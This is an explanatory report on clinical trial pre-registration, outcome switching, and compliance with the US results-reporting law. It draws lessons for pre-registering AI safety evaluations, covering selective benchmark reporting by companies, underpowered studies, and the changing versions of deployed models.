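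Registration is a plausible cause because it stops researchers from choosing the primary outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have made that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two real successes are among the 12. That is almost the same as the rate before 2000.

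### Why the comparison can't prove the cause

None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and make no causal claim.

Two other explanations for the drop are unlikely. Later trials might have found fewer benefits if more of them had compared new drugs with effective existing ones instead of placebos, but the share using placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after). A shortage of promising new drugs could also have caused the drop, but nearly all the trials tested treatments that scientists had already studied.

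Other explanations are still possible. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The NHLBI may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain, or run the trials more strictly.

Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, even if it had already begun. In their table, 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, when the register didn't yet exist in law. Most of these were probably well under way when their researchers registered them. Late registration can still prevent researchers from changing the outcome they measure if nobody has seen the results, but it is weaker than the rule that journals now apply.

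Papers that never specified a primary outcome can't fully explain the drop either. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had this problem. Even if all seven were among the 17 successes, removing them would leave 10 successes out of 23, or 43%. However, the other papers might name an outcome that the researchers had chosen late.

A better test would compare the 17 early successes with their original protocols, where these survive. If most of the trials reported the outcome they had planned, registration couldn't explain much of the change. If many had switched outcomes, the case for registration would be far stronger than it is from comparing dates alone.

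Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 analysis, found that only 33 of 120 such trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. These trials also cover other areas of medicine, so the figure is only a rough guide, but the earlier 57% looks high beside it and the later 8% looks low.

### Changed outcomes despite registration

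Registering an outcome doesn't force anyone to report it. Researchers might register heart attacks within two years as their primary outcome and then report chest pain at six months instead. Anyone can discover the switch by comparing the published paper with the register, but a busy editor may not check.

*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* says that by 2012 researchers had found selective reporting among registered trials. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, from the Bennett Institute at Oxford University, says that journals often let authors misreport the outcomes they had specified in advance. This is one reason the US law requires results to be posted on the register in a standard table, even when a paper already exists.

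Many researchers also register late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017, about a decade after the journals adopted their rule. Despite the journals' rule, only 64% had been registered in advance. Results were on the register for 46%, though not all of the trials were legally required to post them.

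Some researchers have apparently left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results, according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. US law addresses this by counting the reporting deadline from the sponsor's predicted completion date if the sponsor never enters an actual one.

### Compliance with the results law

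DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register and used software to identify every trial whose results were due. On 16 September 2019, there were 4,209 such trials. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The on-time rate had stopped improving in July 2018, only months after the first deadlines.

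These percentages can be calculated only because sponsors had to register the trials. The register keeps one field about some trials' regulatory status confidential. DeVito and colleagues excluded any trial whose coverage depended on that field, to avoid wrongly accusing a sponsor.

After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Sponsors with many registered trials also did much better than those with few, which suggests that experience and staff who track deadlines help. The US government had the worst record of any type of sponsor, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time.

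The law also didn't cover about 93% of the trials on the register in 2019. It doesn't apply, for example, to the earliest drug trials or to trials of talking therapies or surgical techniques.

### Enforcement and the latest figures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019. They found no fines and no public record of other enforcement. The FDA had told them in 2018 that it preferred voluntary compliance and would focus on the riskiest trials and repeat offenders.

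The agency has since begun to send formal notices, but only a few. A sponsor that receives a notice after a private warning has 30 days to correct the problem before it risks a fine. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list showed eight notices between April 2021 and mid-2026, and no fine for any of them. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex.

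On 30 March 2026 the FDA also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. In its announcement, it reported that 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers have no results on the register, which is the most recent official figure (FDA, 2026). Sponsors have therefore submitted results for about 70%, compared with 64% in 2019.

That may be a modest improvement, but the FDA used its own method to decide which studies count, and sponsors of older trials have had years to submit overdue results. The figure also doesn't measure how many sponsors met the deadline, so it can't be compared with the 41%.

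Public pressure is another way to improve compliance. The Bennett Institute's website names every overdue trial and its sponsor, and calculates the fine the FDA could have imposed. A campaign group used this data to contact 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors improved noticeably and others got worse. Even this small gain is hard to attribute to the campaign, because there was no comparison group of similar sponsors who were not contacted.

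### Whether CONSORT improved reporting

The evidence on the CONSORT checklist is favourable but weak. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* (Turner, Moher and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2006 review that linked the checklist to better reports, although some of the studies it included had poor methods. The best evidence is a larger review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises that review. The review used 27 measures of completeness, mostly items on the checklist, and found that journals' endorsement of CONSORT was associated with more complete reporting.

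Endorsement can mean very little, though. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, more than 600 journals endorse the checklist, typically through a line in their instructions to authors. That line may require authors to follow CONSORT or only express support. Journals that endorse it may also have stricter editors, in which case their papers would have been more complete even without the endorsement.

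Reporting improved in the trials Kaplan and Irvin studied but remained incomplete. CONSORT recommends a diagram that accounts for participants at each stage, so that readers can see how many dropped out. Five of the 30 earlier papers included one, compared with 14 of the 25 later ones. The other 11 later papers lacked it, even though they reported large, publicly funded trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, published nearly three decades after the first version, calls the completeness of trial reports inadequate.

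### What carries over to AI evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites CONSORT and pre-registration as examples of what has helped older fields, and the Vioxx case as a warning about selective evidence. It also cautions that not all the lessons will apply to AI.

AI companies face the same temptation as clinical researchers to pick among results. STREAM cites research that found AI companies testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. That research covered general capability tests, but STREAM suggests that similar concerns could arise in safety tests. An AI company can also rerun a test with new prompts in an afternoon, while a heart trial takes years. A registered plan for an AI test should therefore specify how many runs and which versions of the model will count.

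A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, but a company testing whether its model helps people make weapons usually hopes to find none, so the bias can run in a different direction. The AI company can get the result it wants by running a study that is too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers studies that give only some participants access to AI, warns against basing deployment decisions on such underpowered studies.

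If 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI and 40% can with it, a study with 25 people in each group would fail to find a significant difference about two times in three. Registering the outcome in advance wouldn't prevent this. The company would also have to register the number of participants, how it will elicit the model's capabilities, and the smallest effect it would consider dangerous. If registration worked for these tests, readers should expect it to produce alarming results more often, whereas in the trials Kaplan and Irvin studied, it was associated with fewer positive results.

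Drug trials also normally test the same pill that patients later buy, whereas an AI company may test one version of a model, release another and then change its filters. Even the same model can behave differently with different instructions, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites research on how small changes to a prompt affect performance. A registered AI result would apply only to the version and settings in the record, and the company would need to say which later changes require a new test.

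The medical rules get much of their force from the FDA and leading journals. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, and researchers who want to publish in a leading journal have to register their trials first. AI companies publish their own model reports and mostly don't need anyone's approval to release a model. A machine-learning conference could refuse papers on unregistered safety tests, but a company can release a model without presenting a paper. Without a similar check, an AI version of the medical results law would depend on fines, which the FDA has hardly even threatened to impose under the medical law.

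AI development also moves too fast for the medical deadline. STREAM notes that companies write model reports on tight commercial schedules. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by April SecureBio was testing early versions of GPT-5.5. With a year to report, a company could publish its test results after most users had moved on to a newer model. Registration is easier to fit into this pace, because writing a plan for a 200-question test takes far less time than running the test and interpreting the results.

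AI researchers have begun to propose similar registration for AI evaluations. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, two of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, sets out a protocol for registering and reporting them. Manifund's *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a tool that would time-stamp evaluation plans, says that a January draft from the US standards agency NIST also compares setting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. Companies don't yet seem to be registering plans publicly, judging by the empty field for them in Evaluation Cards.
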